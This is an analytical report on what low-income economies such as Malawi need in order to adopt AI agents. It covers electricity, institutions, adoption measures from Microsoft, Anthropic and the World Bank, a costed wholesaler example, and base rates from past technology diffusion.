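# Preconditions for AI agent adoption in low-income economies

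## What an AI agent needs from the country it works in

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a series of steps towards a goal, using software tools, with limited human direction. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* defines agents in much the same way and contrasts them with systems that answer only a single request, such as simple chatbots. Most agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to interpret and produce language. The model reads the goal, picks a step, sends an instruction to another program, reads the result and picks the next step. When a shopkeeper messages a supplier for ten bags of sugar, the supplier's agent might check the stock list, reply with a price, write the invoice, and send a reminder two weeks later if the shopkeeper hasn't paid. A person may approve some of those steps, or none.

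Companies sell AI agents over the internet to customers almost anywhere. Whether a buyer benefits depends on local wages, electricity, internet connections, security of property, maintenance, and enforceable contracts. Several of these are inadequate in the poorest countries, so a forecast of how fast agents will spread through the world economy can be badly wrong for Malawi or Chad.

(African finance has an older use of the word "agent", for the shop or person who exchanges cash for mobile-money balances, the money people keep and send on their phones. "Outlet" is a safer word for that shop.)

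A low-income economy is a country in the lowest of the World Bank's four income groups. Every July the Bank sorts countries by gross national income per person in the previous year. For the year to June 2027, the low-income ceiling is $1,175 a person, according to Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026), and the lower-middle-income ceiling is $4,635. The July 2026 list in *World Bank Economy Classification by Country* (2026) has 25 low-income countries, 21 of them in Africa, including Malawi.

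The low-income grouping measures only income. Togo left the group in 2026 chiefly because a census cut its estimated population by 11.7 percent, according to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026). The recount did not improve Togo's power lines or courts. The group is also far smaller than "the developing world". The World Bank's survey of how firms use AI covered six developing economies (India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand), none of which is low-income. A finding about "developing countries" may well describe places with several times Malawi's income.

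Claims about the spread of AI also tend to conflate access, adoption and depth of use. People have access if the service is on sale and they have some way to reach it. Adoption is regular use in work or daily life. Depth of use is how much adopters use the technology and how demanding the tasks are. A clerk who could open a chatbot but never does has access, while one who uses it to draft the weekly price list has adopted it at a shallow depth. A firm that lets an agent take orders, change stock records and issue invoices uses it deeply, and needs far more from its surroundings to do so. Drafting a letter requires no records, but an agent that promises delivery on Tuesday needs an accurate stock count. The World Bank finds that AI use in developing economies has so far often been shallow, mostly searching, writing and translating.

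### Three ways an agent reaches its user

Low-income countries held less than 0.1 percent of the world's data-centre capacity in June 2025, but a poor country can use AI without its own data centres because computing power trades easily across borders, as Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026) point out in *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*. The delivery mode, meaning how the agent reaches its user, determines what must be in the country itself.

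An AI agent can run in a distant data centre and reach its user by phone. Rori, a mathematics tutor in Ghana, works by text message on basic phones with weak connections, and the World Bank credits it with nearly a full year of learning for as little as $5 a pupil. The user needs only a charged phone and a signal, though getting them can take some effort. Msiska (2026) reports in *Blackouts disrupt businesses* that during Malawi's blackouts, some residents of the Mchinji district climbed hills to telecom towers to charge their phones.

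An agent can also run inside an organisation's own software. Kenya's judiciary uses AI to assign more than 10,000 cases a year to more than 1,500 mediators, which has helped cut a large backlog. To use such software, an organisation needs computers, digital records, and staff who keep the records up to date and act on its output.

The third mode is equipment on the premises. In Bangladesh, AI imaging let clinics screen 40 percent more patients a day for diabetic eye disease. Someone has to power, guard and repair such equipment. Small AI, the World Bank's term for tools that need little power, connectivity or computing, can work without a constant connection, but the owner of an offline device must still be able to charge it and hold on to it.

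These examples make the prospects look somewhat better than they are. Ghana, Kenya and Bangladesh are lower-middle-income countries. The systems are also closer to single-purpose tools than to AI agents, and a tutor that gets a sum wrong does less harm than an agent that ships goods to a customer who never pays.

### Complements and exposure

Economists use the term "complements" for the other things a technology needs to be useful. For AI, the World Bank lists reliable infrastructure, good education, strong institutions, and data in local languages. A complement can be missing even when the technology runs perfectly. One medical AI tool in Nigeria, trained on records from rich countries, recommended far more laboratory tests than local conditions justified.

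The World Bank is optimistic because AI can supply expertise that poor countries lack, but it warns that gains will come slowly where complements, including skills, are missing. These claims can both be true. An agent that works is more valuable where experts are scarce, but it is less likely to work without those complements. The balance depends on how the service is delivered, since a text-message tutor needs much less than a clinic's scanner.

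Rawat, He and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Billion AI Index*, strongly emphasize complements. They argue that where people are using digital technology for the first time, the ability to deploy a system and keep it running under local conditions matters most, ahead of peak performance on tests. The argument is sensible, but the new evidence for it is thin, consisting of eleven interviews, all with people who build AI systems for these markets. The interviewees stressed cost, usability, reliability and trust. Shopkeepers who had declined such a product might have given a different list. Better models also replace some complements. An agent that can read a photograph of a handwritten ledger doesn't need the ledger in a spreadsheet, but users will still need a way to charge their phones, however good the model is.

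Exposure is the share of jobs or tasks that current AI could in principle do or assist. One common index compares the tasks in each occupation with a list of AI capabilities and scores the occupation from 0 to 100. Mahler and colleagues give two reasons why such scores understate the gap between rich and poor countries. Many workers in poor countries have no computer or internet connection, so AI cannot do or assist with their tasks, whatever the score. The index also uses task lists from the United States, so a bookkeeper in Lilongwe who works on paper gets the same score as one in Ohio with accounting software.

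The numbers are low even before that correction. The World Bank estimates that AI could automate less than a tenth of jobs in developing economies and enhance about one in six more, while in high-income economies it could automate more than a third. Malawi is probably below the developing-economy average, since agriculture employs over 80 percent of its people, according to the World Bank's *Overview* of the country. Exposure also does not predict adoption, since managers score high on the index but use AI rather little.

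### Why the power fails

An AI agent needs physical preconditions, meaning power and networks, and institutional ones, meaning secure property, enforceable agreements, and organisations that maintain things. The physical preconditions often fail for institutional reasons, as with Malawi's electricity in 2026.

In August, Malawi had 347 megawatts available against a peak demand of 430, according to allAfrica's *Malawi Warned of More Blackouts After Nkula Plant Failures* (2026). One generating unit had suffered a major failure that month, and the generating company admitted that it was struggling to keep ageing machines running. By September, relief depended on a shipment of spare parts and on electricity from Mozambique (Munthali, 2026, *Blackouts end in sight*). In November, the national distributor, Escom, was pursuing customers who owed it money (Bongololo, 2026, *ESCOM declares war on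 debtors*). Small firms suffered much of the harm. *Blackouts haunt small businesses* (Phiri, 2026) describes a study of 362 small and medium enterprises in four towns, where outages shortened working hours, spoiled stock and raised expenses.

These events are probably linked. A utility that cannot collect its bills has less money for maintenance and for paying the companies that generate its power. Imported spare parts must be paid for in dollars, and Malawi's foreign reserves covered less than one month of imports early in the year, according to the World Bank (2026). Replacing a worn part can therefore take months, so a fault that a solvent utility would fix in days can cause a season of blackouts. None of the news reports traces a particular outage to an unpaid bill, and old turbines break down in well-run companies too. But Mchinji also suggests that, even with the same grid, reliability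 depends on who provides the power. The hilltop towers there had power to spare while the homes below had none, presumably because the tower operators maintain their own supply.

Planned generating capacity is a poor guide to future electricity supply unless someone can pay for its upkeep. Institutions also affect AI agents directly. A thief can take the laptop, a customer can ignore every reminder an agent sends, and a Malawian court has no practical power over a software vendor on another continent.

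### A wholesaler in Malawi

The following example, in which every detail is assumed, puts numbers on these needs. A wholesaler of groceries and household goods in Lilongwe has 12 people: the owner, two clerks, a stock-keeper, two drivers, and six others who load, serve at the counter and guard the premises. It owns three smartphones and one laptop with a spreadsheet. The stock book and credit ledger are on paper, and many customers pay by mobile money. Annual sales are 400 million kwacha, half of them on 30 days' credit.

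The owner is considering an AI agent for orders, stock records and payment reminders. Those tasks now take an assumed 300 hours a month: 150 for orders, 100 for stock and 50 for reminders. That is nearly half the working time of the three office staff, but only about 12 percent of the whole firm's hours, which include physical work, such as unloading the truck, that the agent would not do.

Pay is easier to estimate. WageIndicator's *Minimum Wage* (2026) lists legal minimums from June 2026 of K131,250 a month in micro and small enterprises and K175,875 for drivers of trucks below 30 tonnes. ACCIÓ, the Catalan trade agency, reports an average gross salary of K260,000 to K290,000 a month for early 2026, which is a reasonable guide for the office staff. Actual wages may be lower, since Nation Online's *Govt gazettes new minimum wage* reports that many employers fail to pay the minimum.

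| Monthly cost | Kwacha | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Two clerks and a stock-keeper | 825,000 | K275,000 each, the middle of ACCIÓ's range |
| Two drivers | 351,750 | Legal minimum, WageIndicator |
| Six other workers | 787,500 | Legal minimum for small firms, WageIndicator |
| Payroll, without the owner | 1,964,250 | Sum of the above |
| Part of payroll that goes on orders, stock and reminders | about 397,000 | 300 hours (assumed) at K1,322, for a month of 26 eight-hour days |

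Malawi has two exchange rates, so the dollar value of these sums depends on which one is used. On 27 November 2026 a dollar cost K1,751 at the banks and K5,000 on the black market, according to Nyasa Times' *Black Market Dollar Hits K5,000 As Malawi Official Rate Stays At K1,751* (2026). The office work that the agent might take over therefore costs the firm about $227 a month at the official rate and $79 at the black-market rate. An agent with an assumed price of $20 a month would cost K35,020 at the official rate, or 13 percent of a clerk's pay, and K100,000 at the black-market rate, or 36 percent. With reserves so low, the owner cannot count on finding dollars at the official rate, so the black-market rate is safer for planning. The choice of rate strongly affects the break-even wage, the hourly wage above which an agent is cheaper than a worker.

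However, the firm may gain more from collecting payments sooner than from saving on wages. On these assumptions, customers owe it about K16.7 million at any time, more than eight months of payroll. If reminders brought payments in three days sooner on average, the firm would free up K1.67 million in cash once, about four times the monthly wage cost of all three tasks. But the gain depends on whether customers pay when reminded, and on what the owner can do about those who don't.

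To judge how far and how fast firms like this one will adopt AI agents, a forecaster can start by measuring present use and setting a base rate from the spread of phones, computers and the internet. The forecaster can then test each precondition to look for the binding constraint, the one whose improvement would raise adoption most, given the state of the others. After that, the forecaster can estimate how much to correct a global forecast, and in which direction.

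## Measuring how far adoption has got

Nobody publishes a count of the AI agents in use in Malawi, so forecasters have to infer current use from the number of people who open a chatbot, conversations with one company's model, visits to AI websites, or firms that tell an interviewer they use AI. These measures can give very different results. *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that 97.5 percent of online adults in Kenya told one survey they had used an AI tool in the past month, while another major report put the country's AI use at 8.7 percent.

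The survey covered only people who were already online, which explains only part of the difference. If the same users made up 97.5 percent of online adults and 8.7 percent of all adults, only about 9 percent of Kenyan adults would be online, and the real share is several times higher. The survey probably also reached unusually keen internet users or counted very light use. Using such a figure requires knowing whom the researchers asked, what they counted as use, and which population they divided by.

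### People who use AI

Microsoft publishes the broadest regular estimate, which measures the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product (one that produces text, images or code on request) during the reporting period. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports 27.5 percent for the Global North, roughly the richer economies, and 15.4 percent for the Global South in the first quarter of 2026. Microsoft released second-quarter figures for 147 economies on 21 September, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026).

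| Period | North, % | South, % | Gap, percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9 | 13.1 | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7 | 14.1 | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5 | 15.4 | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8 | 16.2 | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The latest figure for the South, 16.2 percent, comes from the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The article's figure for the United Arab Emirates seems to be out of date, since it gives 70.1 percent, the same as in the first quarter, while the Thai news agency สำนักข่าวอินโฟเควสท์ (2026) gives 73.3 percent. But the figure for the South is probably right, because it is consistent with the other published averages to within about a tenth of a point.

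Relative to where each started, use in the North and the South has grown at nearly the same rate, and the ratio between them has barely changed in a year. Microsoft describes the gap as widening, with use in the North growing more than twice as fast, which is true in percentage points. While use is still low everywhere, the ratio is a safer basis for forecasts, because a group that starts from a smaller base adds fewer points even when it grows equally fast. A forecast that extends the ratio keeps the South's use at a fairly constant fraction of the North's, whereas one that extends the trend in points has the South falling steadily further behind.

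Microsoft observes only a minority of these users directly. It starts from telemetry, the usage data that software sends back to its maker, collected largely from Windows computers. It then adjusts for differences in operating systems, devices, internet access and population. Where most people online have only a phone, the estimate depends heavily on that adjustment, and an error in it could easily be larger than the change from one quarter to the next.

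Microsoft reports that 90.1 percent of people in the North and 65.7 percent in the South have internet access. Dividing AI use by access gives about 31 percent of internet users in the North and 23 percent in the South, so the ratio falls from 1.8 to 1.3. This is weak evidence that lack of internet access is the main obstacle, because the estimates of use already factor in access, so some of the fall follows from the method.

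A bigger problem with applying the South's average adoption rate to Malawi is that the South contains about four-fifths of the world's working-age people. If low-income countries held a tenth of that population and nobody in them used AI, the average would be only about 1.5 percentage points lower than if they matched the rest of the South. The average is therefore almost no guide to adoption in those countries. Microsoft's estimate for an individual country, if there is one, is a better basis for a forecast about that country.

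Microsoft counts anyone who used AI even once in the period, so not every user in its count has adopted AI. The count also leaves out AI that predicts or classifies without generating anything, though the World Bank finds that governments in lower-income countries rely overwhelmingly on this kind. It probably also misses a shopkeeper who orders sugar by text message from a supplier's AI agent, since the shopkeeper never opens an AI product.

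The share of people using AI also changes much more slowly than the use of agents. By Microsoft's count, AI agents proposed 83,000 code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026, a 28-fold rise. Over roughly the same period, the share of the world's working-age people using AI rose from 15.1 to 17.8 percent. Software is an unusually easy setting for agents because the work is already digital and programmers can test the results, so a grocery wholesaler, for example, is unlikely to see a similar rise. Still, a country's share of users could stay flat while its few existing users handed far more work to agents.

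### How use falls with income

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, counts conversations with its own product. Its Anthropic Economic Index scores each country by dividing its share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age people. A country with 1 percent of working-age people and 0.2 percent of Claude use scores 0.2.

Across countries, 1 percent more income per person goes with about 0.7 percent more use. Economists call this an elasticity of 0.7. For two countries A and B it implies:

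use in A ÷ use in B = (income in A ÷ income in B)^0.7

If A has one-fiftieth of B's income, the formula predicts that A has 0.02^0.7, or about one-fifteenth (0.065), of B's use. Use falls less than in proportion to income, so the poorer country has about three times as much use per dollar of income as the richer one.

The prediction is sensitive to the elasticity. At 0.5 the poorer country would have a seventh of the richer country's use, and at 0.9 only one thirty-fourth. The measure of income also matters, because adjusting for lower local prices makes poor countries look considerably less poor. The forecaster therefore has to use the same kind of income figure as the original estimate.

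The economist Ilan Strauss objects that the relationship between income and use is unreliable among middle-income countries and influenced by outliers. This is a serious objection to applying the formula to Malawi. Low-income countries generate few conversations, so the slope depends largely on data from richer countries, and a few very rich countries with very high use could change it. A forecast for Malawi then extends the line to an income level where there is little data to check it against.

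Microsoft's estimates, which aren't based on Claude usage, also suggest that income predicts adoption only loosely. The United States ranked 21st in early 2026, at 31.3 percent, less than half the rate in the United Arab Emirates. Thailand, an upper-middle-income country, was at 13.4 percent in the second quarter, according to the news agency InfoQuest, below the average for the Global South. Adoption can differ by a factor of two between countries with similar incomes, so that is a reasonable minimum margin of error for a prediction from income alone.

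Anthropic's index also covers only one company's product, and people in poor countries may prefer a rival that is cheaper or already on their phones. It counts conversations, so one programmer who uses Claude all day can outweigh many people who use it once a week. It therefore captures depth of use somewhat better than Microsoft's measure, but is worse for estimating how many people use AI at all.

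### Visits to AI websites

The World Bank estimates from web traffic that about 25 percent of internet users in high-income countries use AI, compared with 0.7 percent in low-income countries, a 36-fold gap.

Those are shares of internet users, and most people in low-income countries are not internet users. If 90 percent of people in high-income countries and 25 percent in low-income countries were online, AI users would make up 22.5 percent of the whole population in the rich group and less than 0.2 percent in the poor group, a gap of nearly 130-fold. This is wider than the 36-fold gap among internet users because it includes the effect of having no connection.

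If the income gap between the groups is about fifty-fold, both figures are well above the fifteen-fold gap in use that Anthropic's slope predicts. A 36-fold gap would require an elasticity of about 0.9. Use may fall faster among the poorest countries than a single line through all countries suggests. This would be expected if an AI service needs several things at once, because a country short of power, devices and skills loses users at each step.

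But web traffic may also exaggerate the gap. It leaves out people who reach AI through a phone app, a messaging service or another firm's software, and these routes are probably more important where computers are scarce. When measured use is as low as 0.7 percent, missing one internet user in a hundred would put the estimate at less than half the true figure. The estimate is good evidence that web-based use in low-income countries is very rare, but much weaker evidence that the gap is 36-fold rather than, say, 20-fold.

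### Firms that use agents

People can use a chatbot at home without changing anything at work, so individual use doesn't show whether firms like the wholesaler in Lilongwe have adopted agents. The World Bank's 2026 survey of firms is the closest available evidence because it includes agents. In the six developing economies surveyed, none of them low-income, 10 percent of firms used AI agents or process automation, compared with 24 percent in the United States.

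Process automation covers more than AI agents. It can include older software that follows fixed rules, such as a program that copies each invoice into the accounts. The share of firms with an AI agent may therefore be well below 10 percent.

Firms in developing countries look much closer to American ones on simpler measures of AI use. The World Bank reports that their AI adoption has surged and now matches that of the United States, but that gaps are wider for more complex kinds of AI and between smaller and larger firms. Asking a chatbot to translate a letter and giving an agent control of the stock records both count as using AI, but a firm can start doing the first in an afternoon. A forecaster who relied on the overall adoption rate would miss that these firms were at less than half the American level on agents and automation.

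The bank attributes the rapid uptake partly to digital technologies that firms already had. It also finds that adopters tend to be more productive and have stronger capabilities, including better management. The 10 percent figure may therefore not hold in Malawi, where the wholesaler has one laptop and keeps its credit ledger on paper.

Firms that had not adopted AI mostly blamed a lack of knowledge and high costs. Those answers come from countries that are richer than Malawi and where many firms have steadier electricity. A firm with reliable power has no reason to mention it as an obstacle, so the answers don't show that power is unimportant.

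The AI survey may also miss the smallest businesses. The World Bank's regular Enterprise Surveys sample registered businesses with at least five employees. If the AI survey followed the same rule, it would cover the 12-person wholesaler but not most of its customers. Market traders and household shops employ a large part of the workforce in poor countries, and leaving them out would make business use of AI look more common than it is.

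### Is use low because the work is unsuitable?

The World Bank finds that the gap in AI use between high-income and low-income countries is only partly explained by the amount of physical work in poor countries, which leaves fewer uses for AI. Exposure to AI is about three times as high in high-income countries as in low-income ones, while use is 36 times as high. If use rose in proportion to exposure, a twelve-fold gap would remain for other factors, such as connections, cost, skills and trust, to explain.

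The remaining gap may be somewhat smaller than that, because exposure scores understate the difference between rich and poor countries. For instance, if the true exposure gap were six-fold, a six-fold gap would remain to be explained.

*The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) appears to reach the opposite result. It estimates how much work people could hand over to the AI agents available in October 2026. Two Claude models rated 18,796 task descriptions from a database of American occupations. A task counted as delegable if an agent could carry out substantial steps by itself, even if a person still had to do or check something essential. The researchers then weighted the ratings by the jobs people hold in 146 countries.

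One study found that 22.5 percent of work was delegable in low-income countries and 48.7 percent in high-income countries. Only 1.1 percent of work in low-income countries and 3.7 percent in high-income countries was fully delegable, meaning that a person would only assign the task and accept the result. Each occupation received the same scores in every country, so nearly all of the difference comes from the mix of jobs. Clerical support work scored 78.3 percent, while skilled agricultural work scored 17.4 percent.

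The researchers had predicted that middle-income countries would use AI less than their work would allow. They compared delegability with Claude use per working-age adult in 101 countries and found no such shortfall. In low-income countries they found the opposite, with use closer to the high-income level than delegability was. The World Bank's numbers are hard to reconcile with a quick reading of this result, which is that people in the poorest countries are making unusually good use of limited opportunities.

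The main explanation is probably the unit of measurement. The World Bank divides one rate by another, while Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño convert both quantities into standard deviations, a measure of how widely countries are spread around their average, and subtract one from the other. Their result for low-income economies is a difference of 0.81 standard deviations, which doesn't convert to a ratio.

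Suppose, as an invented example, that 18 percent of adults in a rich country use AI and 0.5 percent do in a poor one, and that the standard deviation across countries is 10 points. Use is 36 times as high in the rich country, and the gap is 1.75 standard deviations. If use in the poor country then quadruples to 2 percent, the ratio falls to 9, but the gap only shrinks to 1.6 standard deviations. A large proportional increase from a very low level therefore barely changes a country's position on this scale. Use also can't fall below zero, which limits how far behind a poor country can appear. Delegability is well above that floor even in Burundi, the lowest country in the index, at 14.7 percent.

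The conflict largely disappears when the delegability figures are expressed as ratios. Delegability is about 2.2 times as high in high-income countries as in low-income ones. Anthropic's slope implies that a fifty-fold difference in income goes with a fifteen-fold difference in use. So even in the Claude data, use in the poorest countries is far lower, relative to high-income countries, than we would expect from the kind of work people do.

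If anything, the different denominators make the two results harder to reconcile. The World Bank divides by internet users, while *The Delegation Divide* divides by working-age adults, most of whom are offline in low-income countries. Dividing by working-age adults should make low-income use look worse, yet the paper's low-income result is the more favourable one.

The choice of countries may have contributed to this result. Judging by the regression's standard errors, only about five of the 101 countries were low-income. If countries with too few Claude conversations to measure were left out, those five would be the better-connected low-income countries. Five countries and one company's product are weak evidence for any conclusion about low-income countries, and the researchers designed their test for middle-income ones.

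The delegability scores are uncertain. One of the two Claude models rated 35.3 percent of the world's work as delegable and the other 51.4 percent. When the researchers changed the instructions to describe the stricter model as a coding agent with tools, the share of sample tasks it rated delegable rose from 37.6 to 56.8 percent. A group of student raters led by one of the researchers broadly agreed with the models on 300 tasks, which gives more confidence in the ranking of tasks than in the exact levels.

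The raters also assumed that the agent would have access to every system it needed, although they flagged access as a barrier for about two-thirds to three-quarters of office work. In Lilongwe the agent would not have that access, because the stock book is on paper. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño rightly call their index an upper bound.

### The effect of language

Poor support for local languages could lower AI use even where people have phones and suitable work. Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025), in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, compared countries after allowing for economic and demographic differences. They estimated that where the main languages have little text for training AI models, the share of people using AI was about 20 percent lower than it would otherwise be. A country that would have had 10 percent of its people using AI would therefore have 8 percent.

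Japan offers some evidence that adoption rises when models handle the local language better. Microsoft reports that between two generations of OpenAI's models, accuracy on a test in Japanese rose from about 50 to 80 percent, and the gap with English shrank from 20 points to 9. Japan's user share later grew by a third in less than a year. The models' better Japanese probably contributed, but the government also introduced new AI policies in the same period, and Japan had few of the other obstacles that Malawi has.

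A 20 percent reduction is small beside a 36-fold gap, so even perfect support for Chichewa, Malawi's most widely spoken language, would not by itself bring use anywhere near the level in rich countries. But language support may matter more for agents than the average suggests. An office worker can switch to English to ask a chatbot for help, but the wholesaler's agent would have to understand whatever its customers write, including misspellings, local brand names and sentences that mix two languages. A common multilingual test that Microsoft cites covers 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba but not Chichewa, so good scores on it are little help to the owner. The owner would learn more from a trial on a few hundred of the firm's own past messages.

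### Choosing a measure

| Question | Best starting point | Correction for a low-income country |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI use in a country growing? | Microsoft's estimate for that country | Look at proportional growth, and distrust small changes where most people have only phones |
| How much use does a country's income predict? | Anthropic's index | Try elasticities from 0.5 to 0.9, and allow at least a factor of two either way |
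| How many people in low-income countries use AI? | World Bank web-traffic estimates | Multiply by the share of people online, then allow for use through apps and messages |
| How many firms use agents? | World Bank firm survey | Start below 10 percent, and lower again for small firms |
| How much work could agents take on? | Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño | Treat it as a ceiling, and check whether the work is digital |

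For firms like the wholesaler, the forecaster can start from the 10 percent in the firm survey. If Malawi's income per person is a fifth of the typical level in the six surveyed countries, an elasticity of 0.7 would reduce use to about a third of that rate, or roughly 3 percent of firms. This is only a rough guess, because it applies an elasticity for conversations with Claude to businesses. The true figure is more likely to be below 3 percent than above it, since the survey category includes older automation and small firms lag behind large ones.

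## Setting a base rate from phones, computers and the internet

A base rate is a first estimate drawn from similar cases in the past. For AI agents in Malawi, the closest cases are phones, computers and the internet, which reached the country earlier. Local details can justify a large correction later, but they are a poor starting point, because a forecaster who starts with the blackouts will probably end up more pessimistic than one who starts with a five-dollar maths tutor.

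Past technology adoption is informative because a country's rank in adopting one technology closely matches its rank in others, as Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006) found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*. They also found that adoption varies across countries about five times as much as income per person does, so a forecast from income alone may understate the gaps.

### Dating a technology's arrival

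The adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's invention and its first use in a country. Records of first use are often missing, so *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) infers the lag from how use grew afterwards.

Their model treats a technology as a stream of versions, each more productive than the last. A country that has just started has few versions in use, so each new one adds a lot. Later versions add less, and growth settles into a steady trend. The bend in the curve reveals how long ago the technology arrived. Leaving out the adjustments for income and for conditions that affect every technology in a country, the equation is roughly:

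log of use = level + trend × year + c × log(year − invention year − lag)

The last bracket is the number of years since arrival, and c is a constant for each technology. The bracket grows by 20 percent between the fifth and sixth years, but by only 2 percent between the fiftieth and fifty-first. If two countries have the same income but growth in computer use is slowing faster in one, that country probably got computers more recently. A longer lag shifts the curve to the right, and a lower level shifts it down.

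Across 15 technologies and 166 countries, the average lag was 45 years. An earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2008), put the average at 47 years and attributed 54 percent of the variation in lags to differences between technologies and only 18 percent to differences between countries. To predict when a technology will arrive, it is therefore more important to choose the right technology for comparison than to know the country. The method produced precise and plausible lags for only two-thirds of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology, mostly because the start of a curve can't be estimated once it has straightened out.

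### Shorter lags, shallower use

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) extended the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries and used the level of each curve to measure depth of use. The table converts the paper's logarithmic estimates of depth into percentages of the average for "Western" countries, a group of 17 rich countries that includes Japan.

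| Technology | Invention year | Average lag, years | Depth in the average country, % | Depth at the 10th percentile, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 75 | 29 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34 | 12 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48 | 23 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55 | 24 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 48 | 16 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47 | 17 |

Adoption lags have shrunk everywhere, and fastest in the countries where they were longest. For each year later a technology was invented, the lag is about 1.1 percent shorter outside the West and 0.8 percent shorter within it. But depth of use outside the West, relative to the Western level, falls by 0.5 percent for each later year of invention, or about 40 percent over a century. In the model, differences in how technologies spread account for three-quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and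 other countries since 1820. During the twentieth century, the gap widened because of differences in depth of use.

This is compatible with another result from Comin and colleagues, that lagging countries catch up at about 4 percent a year within a typical technology. Countries catch up as a technology matures, but many level off well below the leaders, and the remaining gap has tended to be larger for newer technologies.

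The researchers remove the effect of income on demand before calculating the depth figures, so 55 percent for computers does not mean that the average country has 55 percent as many computers per person as the West. The raw gap is wider in a much poorer country. Multiplying these percentages by the prediction from Anthropic's income slope would count the same shortfall twice, because the slope compares whole countries and so already includes much of what poor countries lack besides money.

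More recent evidence looks better for poor countries. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, added six newer technologies for the World Intellectual Property Organization. They found an average lag of 41 years and an average depth in developing economies of 53 percent of the advanced-economy level. The gap in depth was closing for technologies dating from after 1990, and developing economies were ahead on 4G mobile internet, at 135 percent.

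But those post-1990 technologies are just three generations of mobile network (2G, 3G and 4G), and the data measure how many people live within range of a signal, whether or not they use it. In sub-Saharan Africa, according to the newsletter Under Development, 60 percent of people live within range of mobile broadband and don't use it. The evidence is also thin, since only 23 of the 110 countries with 2G data produced a usable estimate. For pre-1990 technologies, including computers and the internet, Fink and colleagues still found that developing economies had fallen further behind in depth of use with newer inventions. The post-1990 result is good news about how quickly companies can build networks, but it is little evidence of what people do with them.

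Some recent technologies have also been slow to arrive. The same estimates give average lags of 37 years for electric cars and 56 for solar power. Both were expensive for decades after their invention, which shows how much a lag depends on the starting date. For mobile phones that date is 1973, about a decade before anyone could buy one. An AI agent invented this year may be on sale in Lilongwe this year, at least to a customer with a dollar card, so its lag in the strict sense could be close to zero.

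### Fast arrival and slow deepening

According to the World Bank, steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40, and computers and the internet 20. By contrast, it reports that middle-income countries supplied half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch.

These figures don't justify extending the series to ten years for AI, or concluding from ChatGPT that the lag has vanished, because they don't all measure the same thing. The first three count the years from when high-income countries began using a technology to when lower-income countries had adopted it widely. This is why the bank's 20 years for computers and the internet is longer than the lags in the table, even though the table's lags start from the invention. The ChatGPT figure is a share of traffic, and about 6 billion people live in middle-income countries, against about 1.4 billion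 in high-income countries. If nearly all the other half of the traffic came from high-income countries, use per person was still about four times as high there.

The World Bank estimates that by April 2025 ChatGPT had reached only 0.7 percent of internet users in low-income countries. The share was 4.7 percent in the lower-middle-income group and 5.8 percent in the upper-middle-income group. The drop between the two poorest groups is much steeper than the drop between the two middle-income groups, so a single lag for all "lower-income countries" could be about right for India and far too short for Malawi.

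The time a technology takes to reach a given number of users is even less informative. The World Bank's *Tipping the scales* notes that fixed telephones took 75 years to reach 100 million users, mobile phones 16, the internet 7 and ChatGPT two months. But 100 million people is little more than 1 percent of the world's population, and all of them could live in rich countries. ChatGPT was also the last and cheapest step in a long series of investments. It spread over phones, computers and networks that people had already paid for, whereas telephone companies had to string wires to every house. The number of users also doesn't show whether they ask one question a month or have given ChatGPT access to their accounts.

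### Why phones were easy

*Under Development* reports that less than 2 percent of adults had a landline across much of sub-Saharan Africa, yet mobile phones spread to about half of adults within two decades. Optimists about AI often have this history in mind.

Phones look less exceptional in the table, with the same average lag as computers and slightly less depth. This is probably partly because Comin and Hobijn assembled the underlying data set by 2009, before much of the African phone boom had happened. The phone's advantage appeared later, when handsets and calls became cheap and many poor people bought phones.

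Several features helped mobile phones spread. Customers could pay in advance, in small amounts, so phone companies didn't have to check credit or collect debts. A basic phone's battery lasted for days, so people without electricity at home could charge it at a shop or a neighbour's house. Callers needed to recognise numbers but not to read. A phone was also useful from the first call, without its owner having to reorganise anything. Someone could save a day's travel by ringing a cousin in town before making the trip. Phone companies handled the hard parts, including power for the towers.

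The best-known evidence that phones also changed how people did business comes from Kerala, in southern India. In *The Digital Provide* (2007), Robert Jensen followed 300 sardine-fishing boats at 15 beach markets every week from 1996 to 2001. Mobile coverage reached three stretches of the coast at different times, so he could compare places that had just gained a signal with places still without one. Before phones, boats nearly always sold at their home beach, and some crews threw fish away while buyers a few miles off went without. Once crews could phone buyers at other beaches from the water, prices across the beaches became much more similar. Waste fell from 5–8 percent of the catch to almost nothing, fishermen's profits rose by about 8 percent, and consumers paid about 4 percent less.

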